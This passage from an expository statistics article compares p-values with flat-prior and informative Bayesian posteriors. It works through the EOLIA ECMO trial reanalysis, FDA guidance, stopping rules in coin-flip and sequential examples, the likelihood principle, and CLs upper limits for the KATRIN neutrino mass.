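Their model also used a flat prior between 0 and 1 for the control group's death rate. Compared with priors that are flat in the log odds of dying in each group, this prior and the nearly flat prior on the log relative risk together amount to adding three imaginary patients to the trial: one death and one survivor in the control group, and one survivor in the ECMO group. These additions raise the probability of benefit to 95.6%. This hardly matters with 249 real patients, but three imaginary ones could change the conclusion of a very small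 trial.

### The same conversion at every threshold

A 96% probability of benefit includes benefits too small to justify the treatment, so Goligher and colleagues also calculated the probability of larger effects. They suggested that an absolute reduction in mortality of 2 percentage points could be worthwhile, since it would save about 500 lives a year in the United States. For a large effect, they used the one EOLIA was designed to detect, a relative risk of 0.67 or an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points.

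These probabilities also follow from the published result. The logarithms of the interval's two ends, 0.55 and 1.04, are −0.598 and 0.039. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the log relative risk is 0.637/3.92, or about 0.16. The estimate is ln 0.76 = −0.274. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the relative risk is below some threshold r is

P(relative risk < r) = Φ((ln r + 0.274)/0.1625)

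where 0.1625 is the standard error before rounding. For r = 0.67, the expression in brackets is −0.78 and the probability is 0.22. An absolute reduction can be converted into a relative risk by assuming, as the reanalysis did, that 46% of patients die without early ECMO.

| Benefit | Relative risk below | Probability from the published interval | Goligher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
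| any reduction in deaths | 1 | 95% | 96% |
| at least 2 percentage points | 0.957 | 92% | 92% |
| the relative risk EOLIA was designed to detect | 0.67 | 22% | 18% |
| at least 20 percentage points | 0.565 | 3% | 2% |

The largest gap, 22% against 18%, comes mostly from using raw counts. The counts give a relative risk of 0.78, which is further from 0.67 than 0.76 is, and a slightly smaller standard error, which makes distant values less probable. Repeating the calculation with the counts and the three imaginary patients gives about 19%, or 18% if the threshold is exactly two-thirds. At a threshold of 1, the smaller standard error roughly cancels the shift in the estimate, so the two methods agree.

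As in the sleep trial, each of these flat-prior probabilities is also a one-sided p-value, so 0.22 is the p-value for the null hypothesis that the relative risk is 0.67 or lower. Calculating this p-value for every possible relative risk gives a curve called the p-value function. In this one-sided form, the curve rises from 0 to 1 like a cumulative probability distribution, and statisticians also call it a confidence distribution.

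For EOLIA, the curve reaches 0.025 at a relative risk of 0.55 (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), 0.5 at 0.76 (the estimate) and 0.975 at 1.04 (the upper end). It gives intervals at other levels in the same way. The curve has the formula given above for the flat-prior posterior, so the whole p-value function contains everything in that posterior, including the probability of a benefit of any given size.

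The single p-value of 0.09 contains much less information, since it gives only one point on the curve. The two-sided version of the curve, which doubles the smaller tail at each relative risk, shows why people misread it. This curve reaches its peak of 1 at a relative risk of 0.76 and falls on both sides. Its height is 0.09 at a relative risk of 1 and also at 0.58, because both are equally far from 0.76 on the log scale. By this measure, the data are as compatible with a 42% reduction in deaths as with no reduction. Someone looking at the full curve would be unlikely to take p = 0.09 as evidence that ECMO doesn't work.

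Frequentists and Bayesians still interpret the curve differently. A Bayesian takes 0.22 to be the probability that this particular relative risk is below 0.67, while a frequentist claims only that intervals taken from such curves have the stated coverage. From 1930 onwards, Fisher tried to derive a probability distribution for the parameter from this kind of curve without using a prior, but most statisticians never accepted his argument.

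### What the informative priors changed

The reanalysis did add information to the trial's data when it used informative priors. Goligher and colleagues defined four to represent the range of opinion among specialists, from strongly enthusiastic to strongly sceptical. They built another from three earlier studies of ECMO, two of which were not randomised.

| Prior | Relative risk (95% interval) | Any benefit | At least 2 points | Relative risk below 0.67 |
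| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| minimally informative | 0.78 (0.56–1.04) | 96% | 92% | 18% |
| moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 (0.63–0.96) | 99% | 97% | 8% |
| strongly sceptical | 0.88 (0.71–1.09) | 88% | 78% | 0% |
| earlier studies | 0.71 (0.55–0.94) | 99% | 98% | 48% |

The strongly sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives only a 5% probability to a relative risk of 0.78 or lower. Its standard deviation is 0.15 on the log scale, so it carries about as much information as a trial of 264 patients that found no difference. Readers can apply this prior using just the published interval. When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the trial estimate, weighted by 1/variance. EOLIA gets a weight of 1/0.1625² = 37.9 and the prior gets 1/0.15² = 44.4, so the posterior mean is −0.274 × 37.9/82.3 = −0.126. This corresponds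 to a relative risk of 0.88, and the probability of benefit is 87%, close to the 88% from the full model.

The moderately enthusiastic prior made a very large benefit less probable because it is tightly concentrated around a relative risk of 0.78. The earlier studies had a larger effect on this question, raising the probability of a relative risk below 0.67 from 18% to 48%. Because of doubts about how those studies were done, Goligher and colleagues repeated the analysis with less weight on each patient from them. The probability of some benefit stayed above 90% even when they cut the weight by 90%.

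The abstract gives a range of 88% to 99% across priors, none of which is centred on harm. The moderately enthusiastic prior assigns a 95% probability to ECMO helping. Its mirror image, centred on a relative risk of 1/0.78 = 1.28, would assign a 95% probability to harm and give a posterior probability of benefit of about 47%. Few specialists held that view, and Goligher and colleagues argue that even their strongly sceptical prior is at the limit of what is reasonable. Still, the lower end of such a range depends on which pessimistic priors the analysts include.

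A 2020 reanalysis of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, another intensive care trial, did include a pessimistic prior. In *Bayesian Analysis in Critical Care Medicine*, Yarnell, Granton and Tomlinson (2020) commend that reanalysis for covering several points of view. They argue that priors make visible the judgements about mechanism and earlier research that conventional papers leave to the discussion section, where researchers don't have to say how much those judgements matter.

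Informative priors also explain how trials with equal p-values can have different posterior probabilities. *Same p-Value, Different Certainty* (2026), an ICCN newsletter for intensive care staff, describes two hypothetical trials with p = 0.04 for mortality, one with a 95% probability of benefit and the other with 76%. Under a flat prior, both probabilities would be 98%. If the first trial had a standard error of 0.05 on the log scale and the second, much smaller trial had one of 0.3, EOLIA's strongly sceptical prior would give probabilities of 97% and 82%, because the prior has more influence on the result of a smaller trial.

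### A direct answer or a new name

Goligher and colleagues make a reasonable case for their approach. Doctors and families want to know how likely a treatment is to help and by how much, and a p-value gives neither. Treating 0.05 as a strict cutoff also led some readers to discount an 11-percentage-point difference in mortality and a confidence interval mostly below 1. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* makes a similar case in a 2026 reanalysis of 130 trials with p-values above 0.05 and 225 with p-values below it. The reanalysis used uninformative priors for illustration and sceptical priors as a check.

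Critics often complain that this renames a non-significant result, and for the flat-prior figures they are right as far as the evidence goes. If the estimate is normal and favours the treatment, a trial with a two-sided p-value above 0.05 must have a flat-prior probability of benefit between 50% and 97.5%. Many "negative" trials will therefore look promising when described this way. The equivalent of a two-sided p-value of 0.05 is 97.5%, so EOLIA falls short by the same margin as before, but readers may compare 96% with the familiar 95% and think the trial met the threshold.

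Reporting the result as a posterior probability can still correct the mistake of reading EOLIA as showing "no benefit". "Probably beneficial, but quite possibly by a small amount" is a better description, though the confidence interval already supported it and the p-value function would too. The Bayesian wording also lets us call 96% the probability that the treatment works, but only if the prior is believable.

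The statistician David Spiegelhalter made this point about ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, which compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock. Its two-sided p-value was 0.06, so a flat prior on the log hazard ratio (a measure of relative death rates over time) gives a 97% probability of benefit. He called that prior "rather naive" in a passage quoted in *David Spiegelhalter’s Gullible Skeptic, and a Bayesian “Hard-Nosed Skeptic” Reanalysis*, but he also objected strongly to the trial's original conclusion of "no effect". Researchers can use an archive of past trials to test how far the flat prior misleads on average.

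*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, a health technology assessment, notes that the EOLIA reanalysis was not planned in advance. It warns that repeated testing can amount to p-hacking, and criticises all the priors except the minimally informative one as too flexible. Goligher and colleagues accept that the analysis was unplanned, but reply that they kept the original hypothesis and primary outcome. The objection has little force against the 96% figure, which the original p-value had already determined, but more against the informative priors, which they chose after the result was known.

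Yarnell, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials in critical care*, reanalysed many trials and found that the Bayesian results agreed with the original verdicts in most cases. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, a 2025 overview, gives the counts. With sceptical priors, the two agreed in 73 of 82 papers. The exceptions were seven of the 78 negative trials, where the probability of a clinically important benefit was above 50%, and two of the four positive trials, where it was not. With enthusiastic priors, the verdict changed for 20 of the negative trials.

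Part of the disagreement arose because the reanalysis tended to set a lower threshold for an important benefit than the original investigators had. Requiring only a better than even chance of benefit is also far from the usual standard for significance. A trial can therefore change from negative to positive with the same data if someone changes the prior, the size of benefit that counts or the probability required.

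Some recent reanalyses instead test whether a treatment has any effect at all. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* used Bayes factors to compare an effect with no effect in 35 fertility trials, and found support for no effect in 22. A trial can have such a result and still give a high probability of benefit, because that probability concerns only the direction of the effect.

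### What the US regulator asks for

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes success criteria of the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and c is the probability required. Most of the argument about EOLIA is in effect about a and c.

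The guidance allows more than one way of choosing a and c. A sponsor can set c to keep a conventional false positive rate, typically 2.5% in a one-sided test, so that a trial of a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of being declared a success. The FDA says this may be useful with non-informative priors. In a trial designed to show that a drug is better than its comparator, a is then zero. For a normal estimate, a flat prior and no interim analyses, c is exactly 0.975, so the Bayesian criterion is the same as the ordinary one-sided test. For more complicated designs, sponsors need simulations to find c.

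The FDA also allows a sponsor to interpret the posterior probability directly, so that a 0.98 probability that a drug is effective means a 0.02 probability that it is ineffective. This interpretation requires a prior that accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial. A prior that gives substantial probability to ECMO changing the death rate a thousandfold would not meet this requirement.

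The draft cautions that no single way of constructing non-informative priors is universally preferred, and that they can depend on the scale. When the data provide little information about a parameter, such a prior can have a large effect by giving weight to values "we know to be unlikely". The FDA nevertheless recommends non-informative priors as a comparison, to show how much an informative prior has changed the result. Sceptical priors have not been standard in drug development, but the draft suggests considering them where, for example, several closely related drugs have failed.

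*considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, disputes arguments from both critics and supporters of Bayesian trials. It broadly sides with the supporters but argues against calling the probability of a positive average effect "the real question of interest", since it is only one summary of the posterior. In EOLIA, for example, the same posterior gives a 96% probability of any benefit and an 18% probability of the benefit the trial was designed to find.

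If a drug had produced EOLIA's results, the 96% probability of benefit from the minimally informative analysis would fall short of a calibrated criterion of 97.5%, just as the one-sided p-value of 0.045 exceeds the usual limit of 0.025. The prior based on earlier studies gives 99%, which might be enough if the FDA agreed to interpret it directly as the probability of benefit. The sponsor would then have to persuade the agency that the prior should include two non-randomised studies, done mostly during a flu pandemic, and that it gave them the right weight.

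## Six coin flips: counted data and the rule for stopping

A coin lands heads five times in a row and then tails. Let θ be its chance of heads. We test the null hypothesis that θ is at most 1/2 against the alternative that θ is greater than 1/2. As in the fertiliser trial, we calculate the one-sided p-value at the edge of the null hypothesis, where θ is exactly 1/2.

To do this, she has to know why the flipping stopped. If the plan was to flip six times, the results at least as extreme as this one are five heads and six heads. These account for 7 of the 64 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 7/64 = 0.109. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, a result at least as extreme is any run of five or more heads before the tail. This happens whenever the first five flips are heads, so the p-value is 1/32 = 0.031. The same six flips are significant at the 5% level under the first-tail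 plan but not under the six-flip plan.

If the prior is the same under both plans, so is the posterior. Under the first-tail plan, the probability of this result is θ⁵(1 − θ). Under the six-flip plan, the probability of five heads is 6θ⁵(1 − θ), because the tail could have come on any of the six flips. The 6 cancels in Bayes' theorem, when we divide by the total probability of the data.

That factor of 6 also accounts for the entire difference between the two p-values. Each p-value is the probability of the observed result plus the probability of a more extreme one. Under either plan, a more extreme result must begin with six heads, which has probability 1/64. The observed result has probability 6/64 under the six-flip plan and 1/64 under the first-tail plan.

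Berger (2024) describes a similar case in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*. Two scientists watch their student collect nine successes and three failures, then both say "That's enough" at the same moment. One had planned 12 observations, which gives a p-value of 0.073. The other had planned to stop at the third failure, which gives 0.033. More data narrow the gap, but slowly. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the p-value is 0.028 if the analyst planned 100 flips and 0.022 if she planned to stop at the 40th tail.

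### A prior for each p-value

The usual priors for a coin are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so the posterior after five heads and a tail is Beta(a + 5, b + 1). The prior is improper if a or b is zero, but the posterior is still proper here because the data include both a head and a tail.

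| Prior | Posterior probability that θ ≤ 1/2 | What it corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(0, 1) | 0.109 | p-value, six-flip plan |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.0625 | mid-p-value, six-flip plan |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.047 | Jeffreys prior, six-flip plan |
| Beta(0, 0) | 0.031 | p-value, first-tail plan |
| Beta(½, 0) | 0.022 | Jeffreys prior, first-tail plan |
| Beta(1, 0) | 0.016 | probability of a more extreme result, either plan |

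The matches with p-values all follow from one fact about beta distributions. If a + b − 1 points are scattered at random between 0 and 1, the a-th smallest has a Beta(a, b) distribution. This is because, for it to land at θ, a − 1 points must fall below θ and b − 1 above it, which makes its density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The a-th smallest point lies below 1/2 exactly when at least a of the points do, and each point has an even chance of doing so. The area under the Beta(a, b) density to the left of 1/2 is therefore the probability of at least a heads in a + b − 1 fair flips.

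Suppose the data are k heads in n flips. With the prior Beta(0, 1), the posterior is Beta(k, n − k + 1), and its area below 1/2 is the probability of at least k heads in n fair flips. This is the p-value for a fixed number of flips. With Beta(0, 0), the area is the probability of at least k heads in n − 1 fair flips. If the plan is to stop at a given number of tails, the last flip has to be a tail, so that probability is the p-value.

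With the flat prior, the area is the probability of at least k + 1 heads in n + 1 fair flips. That can happen in two ways. Either the first n flips contain more than k heads, or they contain exactly k and the extra flip lands heads. If X is the number of heads in n fair flips, then

P(θ ≤ 1/2 | data) = P(X > k) + ½P(X = k)

Statisticians call the right-hand side the mid-p-value, because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. For five heads in six flips it is 1/64 + 3/64 = 0.0625. The flat prior matches the mid-p-value only when the null value is 1/2. If the null value were 0.1, the extra flip would land heads a tenth of the time, so the flat prior would count only a tenth of the observed result's probability. The matches for Beta(0, 1) and Beta(0, 0) hold at any null value.

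So each of the two p-values equals the posterior probability under some weak prior, but no single prior can match both, because a fixed prior gives only one posterior for these six flips.

Even with a fixed plan, a posterior has more trouble matching p-values from counts than from measurements. In the sleep drug trial, the one-sided p-values in the two directions added up to 1, as directional posterior probabilities must. For the six-flip plan, the p-values are 7/64 when testing for a bias to heads and 63/64 when testing for a bias to tails. They add up to more than 1 because both include the probability of the observed result. Beta(0, 1) reproduces the p-value in only one direction, and the other needs Beta(1, 0). Counting half of that probability in each direction, as the mid-p-value does, brings the total back to 1.

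But the mid-p-value is not always valid. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level α in at most a fraction α of experiments. An analyst who rejects fairness whenever the flat-prior probability is 0.0625 or less will reject after five or six heads, which a fair coin produces 10.9% of the time. A test using the ordinary p-value never exceeds its stated error rate, but it can reject a true null hypothesis much less often than that rate allows. At the 5% level with six flips, it rejects only after six heads, which a fair coin produces 1.6% of the time.

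### Priors that start almost certain of the null hypothesis

Fay, Proschan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting p-Values and Confidence Intervals Using Well-Calibrated Null Preference Priors*, interpret the ordinary p-value in Bayesian terms. A null preference prior puts nearly all of its probability on the null hypothesis. It is well calibrated if its posterior is not overconfident about the alternative. Where such priors apply, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is a valid p-value. This includes exact tests for one or two samples, whether sampling stops after a fixed number of trials or after a fixed number of successes or failures.

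Beta(0, 1) is the limit of proper priors such as Beta(0.01, 1), which gives a probability of 99.3% to the null hypothesis that θ is at most 1/2. Nearly all of that 99.3% lies extremely close to zero. The prior gives about an even chance that the coin lands heads less than once in 10³⁰ flips on average, so a single head all but rules out those values. After one head, the distribution is almost exactly flat between 0 and 1, and the remaining five flips bring the probability of the null hypothesis down to 0.109. For the first-tail plan, the prior Beta(0.0001, 0.01) gives the null hypothesis a probability of about 99%, which falls to 0.031 after the six flips.

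Fay and colleagues argue that this helps explain large p-values, which may mean only that there were too few data to overturn a prior belief in the null hypothesis. But the prior is absurd as a description of anyone's beliefs about a coin, and someone testing for a bias to tails would need its mirror image. The prior is better seen as a way to get valid error rates from a Bayesian calculation.

### The Jeffreys prior depends on the plan

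A Bayesian who uses the Jeffreys prior also has to know the stopping rule. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, start from the result that the Fisher information in a sequential experiment is the information in one observation multiplied by the expected number of observations, E(N). For a single parameter, this multiplies the Jeffreys prior by √E(N).

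The six-flip plan always uses six flips, and its Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½). The first-tail plan takes 1/(1 − θ) flips on average, which is 2 for a fair coin and 100 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. This plan should provide more information about coins that nearly always land heads, so its Jeffreys prior gives them more weight and becomes Beta(½, 0). The posterior probability that the coin does not favour heads is 0.047 with the six-flip prior and 0.022 with the first-tail prior.

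Under the six-flip plan, a Beta(0, 1) prior gives the p-value that counts the observed result in full, and Beta(1, 0) gives the p-value that leaves it out. Beta(½, ½) is halfway between these two priors, and Beta(½, 0) is halfway between the corresponding priors for the first-tail plan. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) compares coverage for the two kinds of plan and finds that posterior probabilities match frequencies much better when each plan has its own Jeffreys prior. George Box and George Tiao concluded in 1973 that inferences from the two plans should differ even when the likelihoods are identical.

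This opens a Bayesian analysis to a familiar complaint about p-values. Berger's two scientists would report different posteriors from the same twelve observations because they had different private plans for when to stop. As *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out, the analysis then depends on the "unknown intentions of the researcher."

It also breaks Bayesian updating, in which the posterior from one experiment becomes the prior for the next. Suppose someone flips a coin six times and later runs a separate first-tail experiment with it. If she analyses the six flips first, she starts from Beta(½, ½). If she analyses the first-tail experiment first, she starts from Beta(½, 0) and ends with a different posterior from the same data. She could compute a single Jeffreys prior for the two experiments combined, but she would have to revise it whenever someone ran a new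 kind of experiment. *Safe Testing* (2019) argues that if she changes her plan halfway through, neither the prior for the original sample size nor the prior for the actual one is correct.

People who use such a prior may also not believe it. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, note that Beta(½, ½) makes θ about ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if θ is in the extreme ranges and loses a dollar if it is in the middle one. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians willing to use the prior for testing, and most declined the bet.

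### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's argument

Bayesians who object to priors that depend on the plan usually appeal to the likelihood principle. It holds that all the information an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood function, and that proportional likelihoods carry the same information. Five heads and a tail would then provide the same information about θ under either plan. Both p-values violate this principle, and *The Bayesian Way* acknowledges that analyses using Jeffreys priors may violate it too. A posterior from a fixed prior satisfies it.

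In 1962, Allan Birnbaum surprised statisticians by deriving the likelihood principle from two principles that almost all of them accepted. Under the conditionality principle, if chance decides which experiment to run, only the experiment actually run matters. Berger illustrates this with an employee who is randomly given either a new instrument with variance 1 or an old one with variance 3, and who knows which one she has. She should report the variance of the instrument she used, not the average variance of 2. Under the sufficiency principle, a detail of the data is irrelevant if its probability given the rest of the data doesn't depend on θ.

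To apply this to the coin, suppose a fair toss decides between the six-flip plan and the first-tail plan, and the result is five heads and a tail. By the conditionality principle, the evidence is the same as if the chosen plan had been the only one available. Now suppose we hear the result but not the plan. The odds are 6 to 1 that it was the six-flip plan, because the result has probability 6θ⁵(1 − θ) under that plan and θ⁵(1 − θ) under the first-tail plan. These odds are the same for every θ, so learning the plan would give us no more information about the coin. By the sufficiency principle, the evidence is therefore the same whichever plan it was. Together, the two principles imply that the two plans provide the same evidence when they produce this result.

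In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), the philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes Birnbaum's proof. Frequentists judge evidence by how often a procedure would give such a result. If they ignore which plan the toss selected, they have to average over both plans, which gives a p-value of (0.109 + 0.031)/2 = 0.070. If they take the plan into account, the p-value is 0.109 or 0.031. Birnbaum's use of sufficiency requires the average, but his use of conditionality forbids it, so in Mayo's view he has not shown that frequentists must accept his conclusion.

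Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle, though other statisticians still defend his argument and the philosopher Greg Gandenberger has published a new proof. This dispute matters little to a Bayesian with a proper prior. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) observes that such a Bayesian gets a form of the likelihood principle from conditional probability alone. Birnbaum's proof therefore matters mainly as an attempt to persuade other statisticians.

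### How easily the experiment could mislead

Mayo is a leading defender of error statistics, the view that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), she argues that stopping rules make "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test", which show up in its error rates, and that they are not about private intentions. On this view, the first-tail result is more impressive because a fair coin would produce at least five heads in only 3% of experiments that stop at the first tail.

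Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, tries to make the argument without assuming frequentist statistics. He considers someone sampling fruit flies to decide whether 50% or 60% of a population have white eyes. She stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, her data end up favouring 60% in about 73% of experiments, compared with 50% of experiments if she always samples seven. Fletcher thinks a difference this large should have some effect on how much the data confirm the 60% hypothesis.

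A Bayesian can reply that "favouring 60%" includes very weak evidence. Whenever this experimenter succeeds, the data are at most 1.2 times as probable under 60% as under 50%. In the other 27% of experiments, that ratio averages about 0.53. If the true figure is 50%, the ratio averages exactly 1 over all experiments, whatever her stopping rule, so she can make weak misleading evidence common only by accepting evidence against 60% that tends to be stronger when she fails. Readers who note only which side the ratio favours will often be misled, but they will rarely go far wrong if they consider its size.

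### Repeated looks at normal data

The conflict is sharper when the experimenter can keep collecting data for as long as she likes. Suppose measurements arrive one at a time from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. After n measurements with mean x̄, the z-value is x̄√n. After every measurement, the flat-prior probability that θ is zero or less equals the one-sided p-value for a fixed sample size, as in the sleep drug trial.

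The p-value and the flat-prior posterior therefore also mislead at the same time. Even if θ is exactly zero, the z-value will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, by the law of the iterated logarithm. An experimenter who keeps sampling long enough is certain to reach a p-value below 0.025, and at that moment the flat-prior probability that θ is positive passes 97.5%. With more sampling, it will also pass 99% or 99.9%.

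Even a few extra looks at the data make false conclusions more common. Suppose θ is zero and the analyst announces a direction as soon as the posterior probability for either side reaches 97.5%. She will announce one in 5% of experiments if she looks once, 14% if she looks five times at equal intervals, and 19% if she looks ten times. Fletcher cites simulations from psychology in which researchers took 20 observations per group and added 10 more if the result was not significant, which raised the rate of false positives by about half.

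Frequentists deal with this by adjusting the threshold. In another of Berger's stories, a scientist has 100 observations with a z-value of 2 and would have taken 100 more if the result had not been significant. With two looks, the threshold for a two-sided 5% test rises from 1.96 to 2.18, so he has to continue. After 200 observations the z-value is 2.2, but he admits that he would have collected another 100 if his grant were renewed. The statistician has to wait for the grant decision before she can say whether the result is significant. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability of a positive effect is 97.7% after 100 observations and 98.6% after 200, whether or not the grant is renewed.

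That is convenient, but it means that the flat-prior posterior matches a p-value no frequentist would accept for this experiment. A Jeffreys prior that accounts for the stopping rule shifts the posterior in the right direction. Sun and Berger work out a case where a continuously recorded total drifts up or down at rate θ, and the experiment ends when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the limits are equally far from zero, the experiment lasts longest on average when θ is zero, so the prior peaks there. Since the prior is symmetric with a single peak, Casella and Berger's argument implies that it raises the posterior probability of the null hypothesis above the unadjusted p-value. Such priors can be laborious to compute, because the analyst may have to simulate the experiment thousands of times to estimate its expected length at each value of θ.

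### What Bayesians say in reply

Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, argues that a Bayesian has nothing to correct here. An experimenter who continues until she can reject θ = 0 will eventually succeed whatever θ is, so her success is no evidence about θ. He contrasts this with someone who runs many experiments and reports only those with a mean between 19.99 and 20.01. Such results are far more common if θ is near 20, so a Bayesian has to allow for the selection. The irrelevance of stopping rules therefore doesn't justify ignoring unpublished studies, or ignoring the selection that occurs when an experiment might never end and people hear about it only if it does.

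Giordano also points out that the experimenter has to collect more data under this rule mainly when θ is close to zero. If she first reaches z = 1.96 after a million measurements, the estimate is only 0.002 standard deviations, and the 95% posterior interval runs from 0 to 0.004. The posterior probability of a positive effect is 97.5%, but the probability of an effect above 0.01 is practically zero. The whole posterior therefore shows that any effect is tiny, but this helps only if someone asks about the size of the effect, which can't be read from the probability that it is positive.

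Another reply is that proper priors limit how often anyone can be misled. Suppose a proper prior gives equal probability to positive and negative effects. The posterior probability of a positive effect then reaches 97.5% only when the data are at least 39 times as probable under the positive half of the prior as under the negative half. If the effect comes from the negative half, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 39 is at most 1/39, or 2.6%, however often the experimenter looks. De Heide and Grünwald describe a similar guarantee for an exact null hypothesis. If the null is true, the chance that a Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

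The 2.6% is an average over the negative effects in the prior, so its accuracy depends on the prior. De Heide and Grünwald show how much this matters with simulated t-tests, in which sampling continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were accurate. When they instead set the effect to 0.3 standard deviations, an ordinary size, the stated odds were noticeably too high on average. With a fixed sample size, the same change made the odds only mildly inaccurate.

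Some Bayesians add that the choice of stopping rule can be informative. James Berger and Robert Wolpert suggested that an experimenter who plans to sample until she can reject zero may suspect that the effect is zero, and that a reader could therefore give zero some prior probability. Fletcher answers that the reader would then be learning about θ from what the experimenter knows. The disagreement is about stopping rules that reveal nothing about what the experimenter knows of θ.

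These replies are weakest for a flat prior on the whole line, because its total mass is infinite and so there is no average over which to guarantee anything. A very wide normal prior does have the 2.6% guarantee, but nearly all of its negative effects are so large that no amount of looking would make them seem positive. The guarantee therefore puts almost no limit on errors for effects close to zero, where repeated looks do the most harm. An analyst who thinks such effects are likely and plans to keep checking the data needs a prior that gives small effects substantial weight, and her posterior will then no longer equal the unadjusted p-value.

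## The neutrino mass: a quantity that cannot be negative

Unlike the difference between two drugs or the bias of a coin, a mass can't be negative, although an estimate of it can be. Because of this constraint, the flat-prior posterior no longer matches the p-value, even for a normal estimate with a fixed sample size.

Physicists have known since 1998 that neutrinos have mass, but not how much. The KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe is designed to measure it using tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Each tritium decay releases about 18,600 electronvolts (eV) of energy, which is split between an electron and an antineutrino. The antineutrino always takes at least the energy equivalent of its mass, so the larger that mass is, the fewer electrons come out with nearly the maximum energy.

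The size of this shortfall depends on the square of the mass, m², so KATRIN estimates m². If a few too many electrons happen to arrive near the maximum, the best fit for m² is negative. The overview *KATRIN experiment* (2026) explains that the fit allows negative values so that it can account for such fluctuations.

KATRIN's latest published result, based on 36 million electrons, appears in *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Aker, Batzler and colleagues, 2024). The best fit for m² is −0.14 eV², with an error of 0.13 upwards and 0.15 downwards. The upper limit on the mass at 90% confidence is 0.45 eV by the Lokhov–Tkachov method and 0.31 eV by the Feldman–Cousins method, both of which are frequentist.

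### One p-value divided by another

Let μ be the unknown quantity and x a normally distributed estimate of it with known standard error s. To get an upper limit from p-values, the analyst tests μ = c against μ < c for each possible value c. Low estimates are evidence against μ = c, so the p-value is the probability of an estimate of x or less if μ = c, which is Φ((x − c)/s). The 95% upper limit is the value of c that makes this probability 0.05, which is x + 1.645s.

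Without a boundary, a flat prior would give the same limit, as in the sleep drug trial. Now let the prior be flat for μ ≥ 0 and zero below. The posterior is then the part of the bell curve around x that lies above zero, scaled up to have an area of 1. Before scaling, the area above zero is Φ(x/s) and the area above c is Φ((x − c)/s), so

P(μ > c | x) = Φ((x − c)/s) / Φ(x/s)

The numerator is the p-value for μ = c, and the denominator is the p-value for μ = 0, calculated in the same direction.

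Particle physicists call this ratio CLs. Alexander Read and others developed it around 2000 for the Higgs boson search, to avoid excluding signals that an experiment was not sensitive enough to detect. The numerator is the p-value for signal plus background, and the denominator is the p-value for background alone. If the count is surprisingly low under both hypotheses, both p-values are small, but their ratio may not be.

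For a normally distributed estimate, the CLs limit is also a Bayesian limit with a flat prior. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) gives a sufficient condition for the two limits to agree. *A Practical Guide to Statistical Techniques in Particle Physics* (2024) nevertheless presents CLs as a method that doesn't depend on a prior, and says physicists rarely use Bayesian limits on real data because changing the prior can shift them so much.

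*Equivalence between hybrid CLs and bayesian methods for limit setting* (2014) covers event counts. With b background events expected and n events observed, both methods give

P(N ≤ n | c + b) / P(N ≤ n | b)

where N is a Poisson count with the stated mean and c is the signal being tested. The match is exact even though counts are discrete, unlike the flat prior for the coin, which gave only a mid-p-value.

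The 95% upper limits for a normal estimate are:

| Estimate | P-value alone | Flat prior on μ ≥ 0 (CLs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 2s | 3.645s | 3.66s |
| x = s | 2.645s | 2.73s |
| x = 0 | 1.645s | 1.96s |
| x = −s | 0.645s | 1.41s |
| x = −2s | excludes every possible value | 1.05s |
| x = −3s | excludes every possible value | 0.82s |

When x is well above zero, the denominator is close to 1 and the methods agree. At x = −2s, the p-value for μ = 0 is 0.023 and the p-values for larger μ are smaller, so the test rejects every allowed value of μ. *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* notes that ordinary 90% intervals can also exclude every allowed value.

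This doesn't violate the frequentist guarantee. If the true value is zero, 5% of experiments will end this way, and the method is only guaranteed to be right in the other 95%. But a physicist who gets such a result knows that her limit is wrong. KATRIN came close to this in its first campaign, where the reanalysed best fit was −1.30 eV² with an upward error of 0.95 eV². On a normal approximation, the 90% upper limit from the p-value alone is about −0.08 eV².

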